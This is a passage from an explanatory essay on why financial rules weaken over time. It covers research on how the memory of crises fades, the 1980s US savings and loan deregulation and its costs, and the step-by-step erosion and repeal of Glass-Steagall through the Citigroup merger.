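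Blinder concludes that a rule that looks too strict after a crisis may be about right over its lifetime. Suppose the best capital requirement is 10 percent, and that firms and officials reduce the rule's effect by 0.2 percentage points each year. A rule that starts at 10 percent will fall to an effective 6 percent after 20 years and average 8 percent over that period. A rule that starts at 12 percent will average 10 percent. This argument works only if the decay is that predictable, and firms would still face an overly strict rule in its early years.

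### What people remember

All these accounts depend on people's sense of danger fading. The best evidence that it does comes from household investing. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock and bond returns. Those who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. These differences remained after controls for age, survey year and household characteristics.

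What people learned from past returns was partly specific to the asset. Those who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. If regulators learn in the same way, a mortgage crisis might make them wary of mortgages but not of whatever banks buy next, though the study did not look at regulators.

According to *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), NBER's summary of a study of investors, early investing experiences leave an impression that fades "only very slowly", but recent returns count for more than distant ones. An earlier version of the study linked young investors' high participation in the stock market at the end of the 1990s to that decade's boom years. Caution can therefore fade as people who remember a crash give it less weight, and as people who don't remember it replace them (someone who was 20 in 1933 turned 65 in 1978).

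Even experts seem to rely partly on their own experience, not just on data and history. In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) studied the Federal Open Market Committee, the group within the Federal Reserve that sets US interest rates. For every member since 1951, they estimated the inflation forecast that member would make by learning from the inflation he or she had lived through. These forecasts helped predict how members voted, how worried about inflation they sounded in speeches and how their official projections differed. A 2016 version of the paper contrasted this with the usual assumption in economic models that central bankers form rational beliefs from all the available data.

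The result makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that bank regulators also rely on experience. Inflation changes every year, so each committee member has decades of it to learn from. Banking crises are rare, and many officials will have lived through only one or none.

The timing of American deregulation also suggests that memory is only part of the explanation. The forgetful observer, counting from 1935, when Congress completed the 1930s reforms, would have repealed them in 1957. Congress didn't vote to phase out the ceilings on savings rates until 1980. Memories of the Depression may have delayed the vote, but so may the many bankers who liked rules that limited competition. Congress loosened parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, in 2018, only eight years after passing it. Nearly everyone who voted could remember the crisis, and even the forgetful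 observer would still have put the danger at 40 percent and kept the rule.

### Barr's account and the case for repeal

In his July 2025 speech, Barr says good times should make banks safer, since profitable banks can afford to build up their resources and manage risk better. He thinks the opposite often happens because "humans have short memories". As a crisis recedes, people forget its causes and think another one less likely. They notice the burden of the rules more and value the protection less. He adds that the industry's lobbying becomes more effective and that officials are reluctant to restrain new products that may be useful. Barr thinks many of those who loosen rules mean well but misjudge the long-run effects.

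He advises judging rules over the whole cycle, resisting pressure to loosen them in a boom, and continuing to update them. Updating matters because much of the weakening he describes happens without any loss of support. In the 1920s, for example, banks gained permission to make more real estate loans and do some securities business, but capital requirements did not rise to match the new risks.

Barr chose three episodes that all ended in a bust. They show that rules had weakened before some crises, but not how often weakening a rule leads to a crisis, because he did not examine cases in which governments loosened rules and nothing went wrong. He accepts that repeal is sometimes right.

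Given that caveat, support might instead fall because calm years show what the rules cost. Legislators write rules in a hurry after a crisis, when they know a lot about the damage and little about those costs. The Dodd-Frank Act ran to 2,300 pages and required 243 new sets of rules and 67 studies, and critics soon complained of its complexity and reach. If the rule in the example turned out to cost 0.4 percent of GDP a year instead of 0.2, its benefits would exceed its cost only while the probability of danger was above 50 percent. The careful observer, without forgetting anything, would then repeal it after a single calm year.

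Rules also go out of date. If markets change so much that the rule only cuts the annual risk from 5 to 4 percent, then even if the danger is certain, the rule saves 0.2 percent of GDP a year, which is what it costs. Some old rules make banks less safe, so repealing a rule doesn't always mean a loss of caution. State bans on branches made banks less safe by keeping them undiversified, and Barr adds that the bans also limited local competition and kept many weak banks in business.

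The costs of regulation are hard to measure, and critics can exaggerate them. Blinder accepts that rules can slow innovation, and that over many years this might cost far more than the immediate loss of efficiency. But he doubts that all the lost innovation is valuable, since some new products exist to get around rules or to exploit customers who don't understand what they're buying. He also cites Thomas Philippon's estimate that finance grew from about 3 percent of the US economy around the Second World War to about 8 percent in 2010 without becoming cheaper per unit of service. If the estimate is right, a rule that shrinks the industry may do the economy little harm.

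A legislator who has learned that a rule is costly or obsolete should be able to say what changed, and should still want some protection if the danger remains. One who has merely stopped worrying about the danger can only point to the lack of crises. The repeal of the interest ceilings on savings fits both descriptions, because money market funds had made the ceilings obsolete but Congress added too few safeguards when it lifted them.

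## Savings and loan deregulation in the early 1980s

The ceilings on savings rates mattered most to savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which depended on low-interest deposits. Thrifts took in savings that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money to home buyers for decades at a fixed rate. In 1980 there were almost 4,000 thrifts, and according to Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis*, they held about half of the country's home mortgages. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them and also ran the fund that insured their deposits, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation.

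### A business that needed low interest rates

Suppose a thrift has lent $100 million at 8 percent and pays its depositors 5 percent. It earns $3 million a year before running costs. If it has to pay 11 percent to keep its depositors, it collects $8 million a year and pays out $11 million. In Minsky's terms it has become a Ponzi borrower, even if every home buyer pays on time. It can't avoid the loss by selling the mortgages, because buyers won't pay full price for an 8 percent loan when new ones earn much more. In an example from the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent is worth $80,000 at the new market rate.

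Federal policy had widened the mismatch between thrifts' short-term deposits and long-term mortgages. Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, explain that before the Depression thrifts funded themselves with members' shares, which were supposedly hard to withdraw, and that their mortgages averaged about 11 years. Federal insurance effectively turned the shares into short-term deposits, while mortgages grew longer. Thrifts could not protect themselves with adjustable-rate mortgages, which the government banned until 1981. In 1966 the government extended Regulation Q to thrifts, which held down their deposit costs. Ely, in *Savings and Loan Crisis*, argues that this kept the mismatch going for another 15 years.

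The arrangement had long looked safe. In the 45 years before 1980, only 143 thrifts failed, costing the insurance fund a total of $306 million.

In October 1979 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, decided to restrict the growth of the money supply. Short-term interest rates rose from about 9 percent in June 1979 to more than 15 percent in March 1980. Horvitz and Pettit noted that by 1981 some institutions were paying 20 percent for new funds. On average, thrifts earned 1 percentage point less on their mortgages that year than they paid for their funds. They lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their tangible capital (capital without goodwill and similar items) fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982.

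Those figures valued most mortgages at the amount the thrifts had lent. At market prices, the losses were much larger. Benston and colleagues cite Andrew Carron's estimate that the industry's liabilities exceeded its assets by $44 billion in mid-1981, and Edward Kane's estimate that about two-thirds of thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982, with a combined shortfall of perhaps $109 billion. They caution that such estimates may be too high, because many people expected interest rates to fall and the mortgages to regain some of their value. Even at book value, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in total assets had negative tangible capital at the end of 1982.

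### How Congress and regulators loosened the rules

The insurance fund could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, and the fund had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem, and many officials thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, pointed out that thrifts received mortgage payments in cash, while much of their expense was interest that savers left in their accounts. This suggested that a thrift could keep operating, but it still owed savers that interest.

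Congress had already begun to loosen the rules with the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of March 1980. The act began phasing out the interest ceilings on deposits and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. It allowed federally chartered thrifts to put up to 20 percent of their assets into commercial property, consumer loans and corporate debt, and gave them more power to finance land purchases and construction. It also let the Bank Board set the capital requirement, which had been 5 percent of insured deposits, anywhere from 3 to 6 percent.

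The Bank Board set the minimum net worth for thrifts at 4 percent of deposits in November 1980 and at 3 percent in January 1982. It also kept a rule that gave new thrifts 20 years to build up to the full requirement. If a thrift in its first year needed only a twentieth of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent, the $2 million needed to start one could support about $1.3 billion of deposits. The FDIC gives the same figure for the assets a new thrift could reach by the end of its first year, which would mean leverage of about 650 to 1.

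Lenient accounting made even this requirement easier to meet. From September 1981, a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognized part as an asset. Troubled thrifts could also count as capital the certificates they issued to the insurance fund, often in exchange for the fund's own promissory notes.

The most important change came in July 1982, when the Bank Board let thrifts write off goodwill over up to 40 years instead of ten. Goodwill is an accounting asset that a buyer records when it pays more for a firm than its net assets are worth. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over an insolvent one that owes depositors $100,000 and has a single $100,000 mortgage, now worth $80,000. The buyer records the $20,000 shortfall as goodwill. As the borrower repays the mortgage in full, the buyer also records the $20,000 discount as income, about $2,000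 a year over ten years. Under the old rule, the goodwill write-off cancelled out this income. Under the new one, the buyer could write off only $500 a year and report $1,500 of annual profit from taking over an insolvent firm. By December 1983 goodwill made up 67 percent of the capital that thrifts reported to their regulator.

In April 1982 the Bank Board relaxed its ownership rules. Previously, a federally chartered thrift that issued stock needed at least 400 shareholders, three-quarters of them local, and no individual could own more than 10 percent. The new rules let one person own an entire thrift and pay for it with land instead of cash. That made thrifts attractive to property developers, who could borrow from the thrifts they owned.

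The Garn-St Germain Depository Institutions Act of October 1982 loosened the rules further, allowing thrifts to put up to 40 percent of their assets into commercial real estate loans, 30 percent into consumer loans and 10 percent into commercial and agricultural loans. The act removed the statutory limit on how much they could lend against a property's value, which let them finance a developer's entire project. It also replaced the capital range with a requirement for "adequate reserves" in a form satisfactory to the insurance fund.

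Some states loosened their rules to stop thrifts from switching to federal charters. Between 1980 and 1982, the assets of California's state-chartered thrifts fell from $82 billion to less than $30 billion. From January 1983, the state let them invest without limit in real estate. Texas let its thrifts invest in real estate up to the amount of their capital, and put another 10 percent of assets into service corporations, which were subsidiaries that could do other kinds of business. Federal insurance also covered deposits at state-chartered thrifts, so a state could attract thrifts with generous rules and leave most of the cost of failures to the rest of the country.

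Supervision weakened while thrifts entered businesses that were new to them. Until then, examiners had mainly checked whether thrifts followed the rules, since home mortgages rarely caused losses. The Bank Board paid its examiners an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts hired away many of the experienced ones. When the Bank Board moved its southwestern office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, examinations in the district fell by a third and stayed low for the next two years. California's thrift department shrank from 178 employees in 1978 to 44 in 1983.

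### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

An insolvent firm has an unusually strong reason to take risks. Suppose a thrift has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. If the regulator closes it, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses 5. Suppose instead that it stays open and makes a bet with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 30.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
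| Closed now | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet succeeds | 115 | 15 | 0 |
| Bet fails | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| Average with the bet | 90 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The bet loses 5 on average, but it raises the owners' expected payoff from zero to 7.5 and the insurer's expected loss from 5 to 17.5. Owners with enough of their own money at stake would refuse the same bet. If the thrift had assets of 130 and the same deposits, its owners would have 30 of capital. The bet would leave them with 50 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 25, which is less than the 30 they started with. In this example, owners gain from the bet whenever their capital is below 20. The cuts in capital requirements therefore encouraged gambling even among thrifts that were still solvent.

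A thrift needed new money to make such bets, and it could now raise as much as it wanted by paying higher interest than its competitors. Empire Savings in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million of assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. When it failed in March 1984, large certificates of deposit made up over 90 percent of its liabilities. Thrift industry assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985, compared with about 24 percent at banks. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986.

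Much of the money went into loans to developers, which let thrifts report profits before anyone had paid them. In an FDIC example, a developer needs $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest with a 4 percent fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the $240,000 in interest and the $40,000 fee out of the loan. The developer has nothing to pay for two years, so the loan can't fall behind, and the thrift books the fee as income immediately. It can then hide losses on old loans simply by making new ones. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees made up nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

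The thrifts' gambling also hurt careful lenders. Sound banks and thrifts in Texas had to pay roughly half a percentage point more for deposits because insolvent thrifts kept bidding for them. Banks copied some of those thrifts' loan terms to keep their borrowers. By 1987 Texas had so many unwanted buildings that, as Robinson recounts, the insurance fund found it cheaper to burn some unfinished condominiums than to try to sell them.

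### The attempt to tighten, and Lincoln Savings

Edwin Gray, who became chairman of the Bank Board in 1983, tried to slow the growth. In 1984 he and the FDIC proposed to deny insurance to most deposits placed by brokers, but a federal court found the rule illegal. In 1985 the Bank Board began requiring thrifts to get approval before putting more than 10 percent of their assets into direct investments, such as land and shares, or growing by more than 25 percent a year. The industry's growth fell by more than half that year. The industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fought Gray's measures, and some critics called the regulators "Gestapo-like".

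The Bank Board also generally had to wait until a thrift was insolvent under the Board's own lenient accounting rules before acting. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts with $360 billion of assets were insolvent on a tangible basis, but only 71 of them, with $15 billion, were insolvent by the Bank Board's measure.

Lincoln Savings, a state-chartered thrift in California, shows how these changes worked together. Charles Keating, an Arizona property developer, bought it in 1984 for $51 million, although it reportedly owed over $100 million more than its assets were worth. The price makes sense if he was buying access to insured deposits and the freedom to invest them. Under Keating, Lincoln moved from home loans into land, hotels and junk bonds, and examiners in San Francisco began investigating whether it had broken the limit on direct investments.

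In April 1987 five senators who had received political contributions from Keating met with regulators about Lincoln: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. Soon afterward, the San Francisco office recommended seizing Lincoln. Danny Wall, who had replaced Gray as chairman, moved the case to Washington instead, and Lincoln stayed open until April 1989. FDIC's *The S&L Crisis* places Lincoln among the costliest thrift failures, and estimates of the loss run to about $3 billion. The senators' part in the delay is hard to separate from Wall's general reluctance to close thrifts, which he lacked the money to do properly.

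### What it cost

The FDIC's figures show how far closures fell behind insolvencies.

| Year | Failures | Estimated cost to the insurance fund | Insolvent thrifts (tangible basis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 11 | $0.2bn | 43 |
| 1981 | 34 | $1.9bn | 112 |
| 1982 | 73 | $1.5bn | 415 |
| 1983 | 51 | $0.4bn | 515 |
| 1984 | 26 | $0.9bn | 695 |
| 1985 | 54 | $7.4bn | 705 |
| 1986 | 65 | $9.1bn | 672 |
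| 1987 | 59 | $5.7bn | 672 |
| 1988 | 190 | $46.7bn | 508 |

The failure figures exclude mergers that regulators arranged at no cost to the deposit insurance fund. There were 184 of these in 1982 alone. Failures cost the fund about 7 cents per dollar of the failed thrifts' assets in 1982 and about 48 cents in 1988. Some of that increase may reflect which thrifts regulators chose to close each year.

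From 1989 to 1995 a new federal agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, closed another 747 thrifts. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the total cost of the crisis at $160.1 billion in its *Financial Audit* (1996). Taxpayers bore $132.1 billion of that, or 83 percent, and the industry and other private sources paid the rest. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, Curry and Shibut later revised the total to $152.9 billion, including $123.8 billion from taxpayers.

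Adding interest on the money the government borrowed gives a much larger figure. The Los Angeles Times, in *GAO Estimates Final Cost of S&L Bailout at $480.9 Billion*, reported a total that included some $320 billion in interest. Curry and Shibut reject this method. Someone who buys a $100,000 house with a 30-year loan at 10 percent pays more than $300,000 in all, but the house still cost $100,000. The GAO also warns in its own audit that adding interest to the amount borrowed overstates the economic cost.

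### Which cause mattered most

Interest rates started the crisis but don't account for its final size. Rates fell sharply after 1982 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again, but the expensive failures came later. The FDIC thinks high-risk development loans and the mortgages on the same properties were most likely the main cause of failures after 1982. Much of the blame therefore falls on the new lending powers, though taxes and oil also played a part. Congress encouraged commercial building with a tax cut in 1981 and withdrew the benefit in 1986, just as falling oil prices were damaging the Texas economy.

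Benston and colleagues doubt that the new powers were decisive. When they wrote, they knew of no published evidence to support the asset limits that Congress restored in 1989. They also note that Nebraska and Wisconsin had relatively few failures, though neither state set a dollar limit on direct investment in real estate. Broad powers were evidently not enough to ruin a state's thrifts without a property bust or many insolvent owners.

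Mutual savings banks are the best comparison, because they had a similar mismatch but were mostly insured by the FDIC. The FDIC also practiced forbearance, and let weak savings banks count special certificates as capital. But it had the money to close the worst ones, restricted the growth of others, and relied less on accounting devices. Some still failed later, at a small fraction of what the thrifts cost. Forbearance was therefore most dangerous when regulators also let insolvent firms grow and take new risks. This account is the FDIC's judgment of its own record, but the 1993 commission also thought the FDIC's forbearance worked better than the thrift regulators' did.

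Fraud attracted the most publicity but probably mattered much less than other causes. Ely attributes $5 billion of the cost, about 3 percent, to crime, and argues that theft cost taxpayers money only where regulators had left an insolvent thrift open. He also plays down the higher deposit insurance limit, because under the old limit of $40,000 a saver with $200,000 could have insured all of it by using five thrifts instead of two. The 1993 commission concluded that the higher limit had made the problem worse, though both treat deposit insurance itself as fundamental to the problem.

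Most of the evidence suggests that closing troubled thrifts earlier would have saved a great deal of money. Woodward (1993), an economist on the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, found that most of them never recovered, though some officials had hoped they would with time. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that delay accounted for $66 billion of the $127 billion cost, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. Brian Olasov, one of Benston's co-authors, called the budget office's research fundamentally flawed, but a letter in American Banker's *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout* rejected that criticism.

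The 1993 commission's estimate implies a larger saving from early closure. The commission put the cost of closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 at $25 billion, assuming that their liabilities exceeded their tangible assets by only 10 percent. At 9 percent interest, that would have grown to about $42 billion by early 1989, far below the final cost of $160 billion. If the true gap was 20 percent, the cost would have been about $50 billion in 1983 and $84 billion by 1989, and early closure would have saved roughly half of the final cost.

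Ely goes further, arguing that there would have been little or no real waste if regulators had closed every insolvent thrift by mid-1983. He calculates that over half the losses were compound interest on earlier losses. That share overstates the cost of delay, because the government would also have paid interest on money it borrowed to close thrifts in 1983. The money thrifts spent on unneeded buildings was a clearer loss.

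### Calm before the crisis, distress during the deregulation

The thrift crisis only partly fits the account in which long calm leads to deregulation. Decades with few failures made it look safe to fund long-term mortgages with short-term deposits, and left the industry with a small insurance fund and weak examiners. But Congress and the Bank Board did most of their deregulating between 1980 and 1982, when thrifts were losing money or about to. They were trying to rescue the industry without paying for it, which they had reason to do even if they remembered the danger.

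Since the early 1970s, reformers had recommended letting thrifts make other kinds of loans, together with changes to deposit insurance and stronger supervision. If Congress had acted then, solvent thrifts might have diversified gradually, with their owners' money at risk. Instead, Congress acted when many thrifts had little capital left to lose, and it granted the new powers without the safeguards. The resistance to Gray fits Gerding's description more closely. In 1984 and 1985, property was booming in much of the country, and the owners of fast-growing thrifts could point to high reported profits when they asked Congress to restrain the regulator.

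Congress tightened the rules only after the damage was done. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 abolished the Bank Board and its insurance fund, moved thrift insurance to the FDIC and created the Resolution Trust Corporation. It also changed the limit on a thrift's commercial real estate loans from 40 percent of its assets to four times its capital, so a thrift without capital could no longer make them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 required the FDIC to charge riskier institutions higher premiums. It also introduced prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to restrict a bank or thrift as its capital falls and normally to close it before the capital is gone.

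In 1989 Congress undid the forbearance by ordering thrifts to stop counting the old goodwill as capital within five years, which pushed a number of them into or close to insolvency. Some had taken over failing competitors because regulators promised that they could count the goodwill, and they sued. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable to three of them, with about 120 similar lawsuits pending.

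## How Glass-Steagall was worn down and repealed, 1933 to 1999

In 1989, the Federal Reserve was loosening the Glass-Steagall restrictions on banks while Congress was tightening the rules for thrifts. Four sections of the Banking Act of 1933 are usually called the Glass-Steagall Act, after Senator Carter Glass and Representative Henry Steagall. They separated deposit-taking from underwriting, in which a firm buys a new issue of shares or bonds and resells it to investors, and from dealing, in which a firm trades securities for its own account.

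### What the four sections forbade

| Section | What it forbade | After 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | National banks underwriting or dealing in most securities | In force |
| 20 | Federal Reserve member banks having affiliates "engaged principally" in securities | Repealed |
| 21 | Securities firms taking deposits | In force |
| 32 | Member banks sharing directors, officers or employees with firms "primarily engaged" in securities | Repealed |

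The text of Glass-Steagall, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Permissible Securities Activities of Commercial Banks Under the Glass-Steagall Act*, was strict in some places and loose in others. Section 21 barred securities firms from taking deposits "to any extent whatever". Section 20 covered only affiliates (companies under the same control as the bank) that were "engaged principally" in securities, and Congress didn't define the phrase. Under exceptions in Section 16, a bank could underwrite and trade US government bonds without limit, along with bonds backed by the general revenues of states and cities.

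J.P. Morgan & Co. had done both commercial and investment banking, so it had to split. It remained a commercial bank, and some of its partners and employees founded the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The act put no limit on how large either firm could grow.

Congress passed Glass-Steagall in response to abuses that Ferdinand Pecora, chief counsel to a Senate committee, exposed in hearings on the crash of 1929. The committee reported that banks had used their securities affiliates to speculate in the banks' own shares and manipulate prices. When depositors asked for impartial investment advice, banks sent them to the affiliates, which sold them securities the affiliates wanted to get rid of.

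Owning both a commercial bank and a securities business also creates a subtler conflict of interest. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a company that is likely to default. The bank's securities affiliate sells $10 million of the company's bonds to the public, and the company uses the money to repay the bank. When the company fails, investors bear a loss that would otherwise have fallen on the bank.

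Later research found little sign that such dealing was common. The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) cites several studies in a footnote. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found that bank affiliates underwrote higher-quality securities than independent investment banks did in 1921–29, and that the affiliates' securities performed better than comparable issues. James Ang and Terry Richardson found lower default rates on bonds that bank affiliates underwrote between 1926 and 1934. The economic historian Eugene White found in 1986 that national banks with securities affiliates were less likely than other national banks to fail in the early 1930s.

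The bond studies are good evidence that affiliates did not routinely unload bad debt on the public. They don't test the other charges, such as speculation in a bank's own shares. White's comparison is harder to interpret because the banks with affiliates tended to be large city banks, which had other advantages over small rural ones.

### Banks ask for more room

For several decades after 1933, banks made little effort to expand into securities. They became more interested in the 1970s, when they were losing depositors and borrowers to securities firms. Savers were moving to money market funds, and large companies could often borrow more cheaply by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, to investors.

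In the 1960s, the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters and supervises national banks, allowed them to offer pooled investment funds that closely resembled mutual funds. A securities industry group sued, and in the first important court case over Glass-Steagall, *Investment Company Institute v. Camp* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the funds were illegal. The Court described the "subtle hazards" Congress had wanted to avoid, such as a bank rescuing a failing fund to protect its own reputation or giving customers bad advice to help the fund succeed.

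The ruling nevertheless made later expansion easier. The Court said that judges should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable reading of the law, and faulted the Comptroller for not offering one. The Comptroller and the Federal Reserve then began writing long legal justifications for their approvals. When competitors sued, judges asked whether the regulator's reading was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than whether it was the best reading. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller could approve activities the statute didn't list, though it suggested that running a travel agency might go too far.

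Some officials had also come to see the old caution as a mistake. In 1974 the Comptroller reversed an earlier ruling on brokerage charges and called the views of regulators after the Depression "ultra-conservative". The Congressional Research Service suggests that regulators may have grown less cautious with time. The Comptroller's remark fits that explanation, but the Comptroller was also watching banks lose business, so it is hard to separate fading memories of the Depression from commercial pressure.

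### What "engaged principally" came to mean

In December 1986 the Federal Reserve used the vague word "principally" in section 20 to let Bankers Trust, a large New York bank, place commercial paper with investors through an affiliate. It considered reading the word as "chiefly", which would have let restricted securities make up almost half of an affiliate's business, but chose the stricter "substantially", which required a much lower limit. It measured restricted securities business as a share of the affiliate's revenue.

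The Federal Reserve favoured the banks by deciding that revenue from government bonds would not count as restricted, since section 16 let banks underwrite those bonds. An affiliate's business could therefore be entirely in securities, as long as most of its revenue came from the permitted kinds.

On April 30, 1987, the Federal Reserve let Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust set up affiliates to underwrite and deal in commercial paper, some municipal bonds and mortgage-related securities. This business could bring in no more than 5 percent of an affiliate's revenue. A month earlier the Senate had passed a bill to suspend such approvals until March 1988, but the bill was not yet law, and the Federal Reserve said it had to decide the applications within fixed deadlines.

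The vote was 3 to 2, with Governors Johnson, Seger and Heller in favour and Chairman Paul Volcker and Governor Angell against. Frontline's *The Long Demise of Glass-Steagall* reports that Volcker feared banks would lower their lending standards to win lucrative securities business and sell bad loans to the public. He and Angell gave a different reason in their dissent, published with the order (Federal Reserve 1987). They supported letting affiliates do this business but thought the law forbade it. Government bonds were plainly securities, they argued, so these affiliates would be "wholly engaged" in securities. They objected to using government bonds to "bootstrap" business that Congress had meant to restrain, and asked Congress to change the law. Volcker may have held both views, but the dissent is better evidence of why he voted no.

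The majority imposed restrictions, known as firewalls, to separate the affiliates from their banks. A bank could not lend investors money to buy securities its affiliate was underwriting, or lend the issuer money to pay interest on them. It could not buy those securities for itself until 60 days after the underwriting ended. The bank and the affiliate needed separate offices and could not share directors, officers or employees. Many of these rules dealt with the conflicts of interest that Pecora had exposed.

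In January 1989 the Federal Reserve let five banking companies underwrite and deal in any kind of corporate debt or shares, and later that year it raised the revenue limit to 10 percent. In December 1996 it raised the limit to 25 percent, effective March 6, 1997. The middle column of the table shows how much restricted revenue an affiliate could add under each limit if it earned $900 million a year from government bonds and other permitted business. The last column shows how much permitted revenue an affiliate would need to support $300 million of restricted revenue.

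| Limit | Restricted revenue allowed with $900m permitted | Permitted revenue needed for $300m restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1987) | $47m | $5,700m |
| 10% (1989) | $100m | $2,700m |
| 25% (1997) | $300m | $900m |

The limits therefore favoured banks with large government bond businesses, as Volcker and Angell had pointed out. The restricted business could also be large in absolute terms, because a federal appeals court had struck down the Federal Reserve's original rule limiting each affiliate to 5 percent of the market in any type of restricted security. The court reasoned that Congress had worried about banks becoming too involved in securities, which a market share limit did not prevent.

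By early 1997, 40 banking companies had securities affiliates. Two of the ten largest underwriters of American corporate debt in the first half of 1996 belonged to banking organizations, according to *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* (Kwan 1997). The affiliates had made less progress in underwriting shares, which paid higher fees but required new research and sales staff. The most active affiliates were already close to the 10 percent limit, which may have discouraged this hiring.

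### The argument for 25 percent

The Federal Reserve argued in 1996 that the 10 percent limit on restricted revenue had become stricter than it intended. Brokerage commissions had fallen, which reduced permitted revenue even when an affiliate did the same amount of business. An affiliate with $900 million of permitted revenue and $90 million of restricted revenue would earn 9 percent of its total from restricted business. If lower commissions cut its permitted revenue to $600 million, the restricted share would rise to 13 percent and break the limit, even though the affiliate had not underwritten any more securities. Affiliates had also moved into corporate bonds and shares, which brought in more revenue than commercial paper for the same volume of business.

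These changes justified some increase, but did not clearly justify raising the limit to 25 percent. The Federal Reserve supported that figure by pointing to New York State's banking department, which had read the same phrase in a state law as allowing 25 percent. It also argued that securities firms before 1933 had commonly earned more than 25 percent of their income from underwriting and dealing, so the new limit would still exclude the kind of firm Congress had in mind. One leading underwriter, Eastman, Dillon & Co., earned between 26 and 40 percent of its revenue from underwriting.

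Of the 42 public comments, 34 supported the change, and 26 came from banks and their trade groups. The Securities Industry Association opposed it, arguing that banks would soon be able to buy the largest investment banks and would then have little reason to support a new law. The Federal Reserve replied that it was unclear whether the largest investment banks would meet even the 25 percent test.

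The Federal Reserve relied heavily on its nine years of supervising the affiliates, which it believed had shown that banking companies could manage the risks. But those affiliates had operated behind firewalls and under limits of 5 or 10 percent, so their record was better evidence that a small underwriting business was safe than that a large one would be. In August 1997 the Federal Reserve also removed many of the firewalls, saying that the risks had proved "manageable". It had a better argument than the good record for removing several of them, because a newer law had already made them redundant by requiring banks to deal with their affiliates on ordinary commercial terms.

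Bankers Trust bought the investment bank Alex. Brown & Co. in 1997, the first such purchase by an American bank. According to Frontline, the 25 percent limit had made Glass-Steagall "effectively obsolete", though other laws still kept banks out of insurance underwriting.

### Why repeal took so long

Congress had been trying to change the law throughout this period. The Senate passed bills to lift major restrictions in 1984 and 1988, but the House blocked both. In 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration proposed repeal and won the support of the banking committees in both chambers, but the full House voted it down. Both committees approved bills in 1995, but negotiations on a compromise failed.

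The bills set insurers, securities firms, large banks and small banks against one another, because each wanted to enter the others' markets while protecting its own. Securities firms had sued to stop the Federal Reserve's orders of 1987 and 1989, and lost both times. The Federal Reserve also competed with the Treasury and the Comptroller over who would be the main regulator. These rivalries may have done more to keep Glass-Steagall in place for so long than Congress's memory of the 1929 crash.

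By the late 1990s, the banking, securities and insurance industries each had less to protect, because banks could already underwrite securities, and insurers and securities firms had found ways into banking. *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and Financial Integration* (Furlong, 2000) notes that Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley Dean Witter owned deposit-taking institutions, as did 12 of the 20 largest life insurers, mostly by buying thrifts. A general law would let all firms in the three industries combine these businesses, as many were already doing through exceptions.

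### Citigroup

On April 6, 1998, the bank holding company Citicorp and the insurer Travelers announced a $70 billion merger to form Citigroup. Travelers also owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. The combined company would have two years to sell the businesses the law didn't allow it to keep, and the Federal Reserve could extend that by up to three years. Sanford Weill of Travelers and John Reed of Citicorp expected Congress to change the law before they had to sell anything.

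Insurance was the greater legal obstacle. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 kept companies that owned banks out of insurance underwriting. The securities business was closer to what the Federal Reserve already allowed, though Citigroup still had to bring it into line with Glass-Steagall. Weill had discussed the plan with Alan Greenspan, who succeeded Volcker as chairman in 1987, and later told the *Washington Post* that Greenspan's response had been positive. The Federal Reserve approved the merger that September on condition that Citigroup comply within two years.

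The merger put pressure on Congress, which had shelved its latest repeal bill a week before the announcement. If Congress did nothing, regulators would eventually have to break up the world's largest financial services company. In May 1998 the House passed a bill by 214 votes to 213, but the session ended before both chambers agreed on a law.

One evening in October 1999, negotiations stalled over the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to serve poor neighbourhoods. Weill telephoned President Clinton, and negotiators reached a deal at 2:45 the next morning, though it is unclear whether the call made any difference. Robert Rubin, who had left the Treasury a few months earlier, joined Citigroup's leadership within days of the deal.

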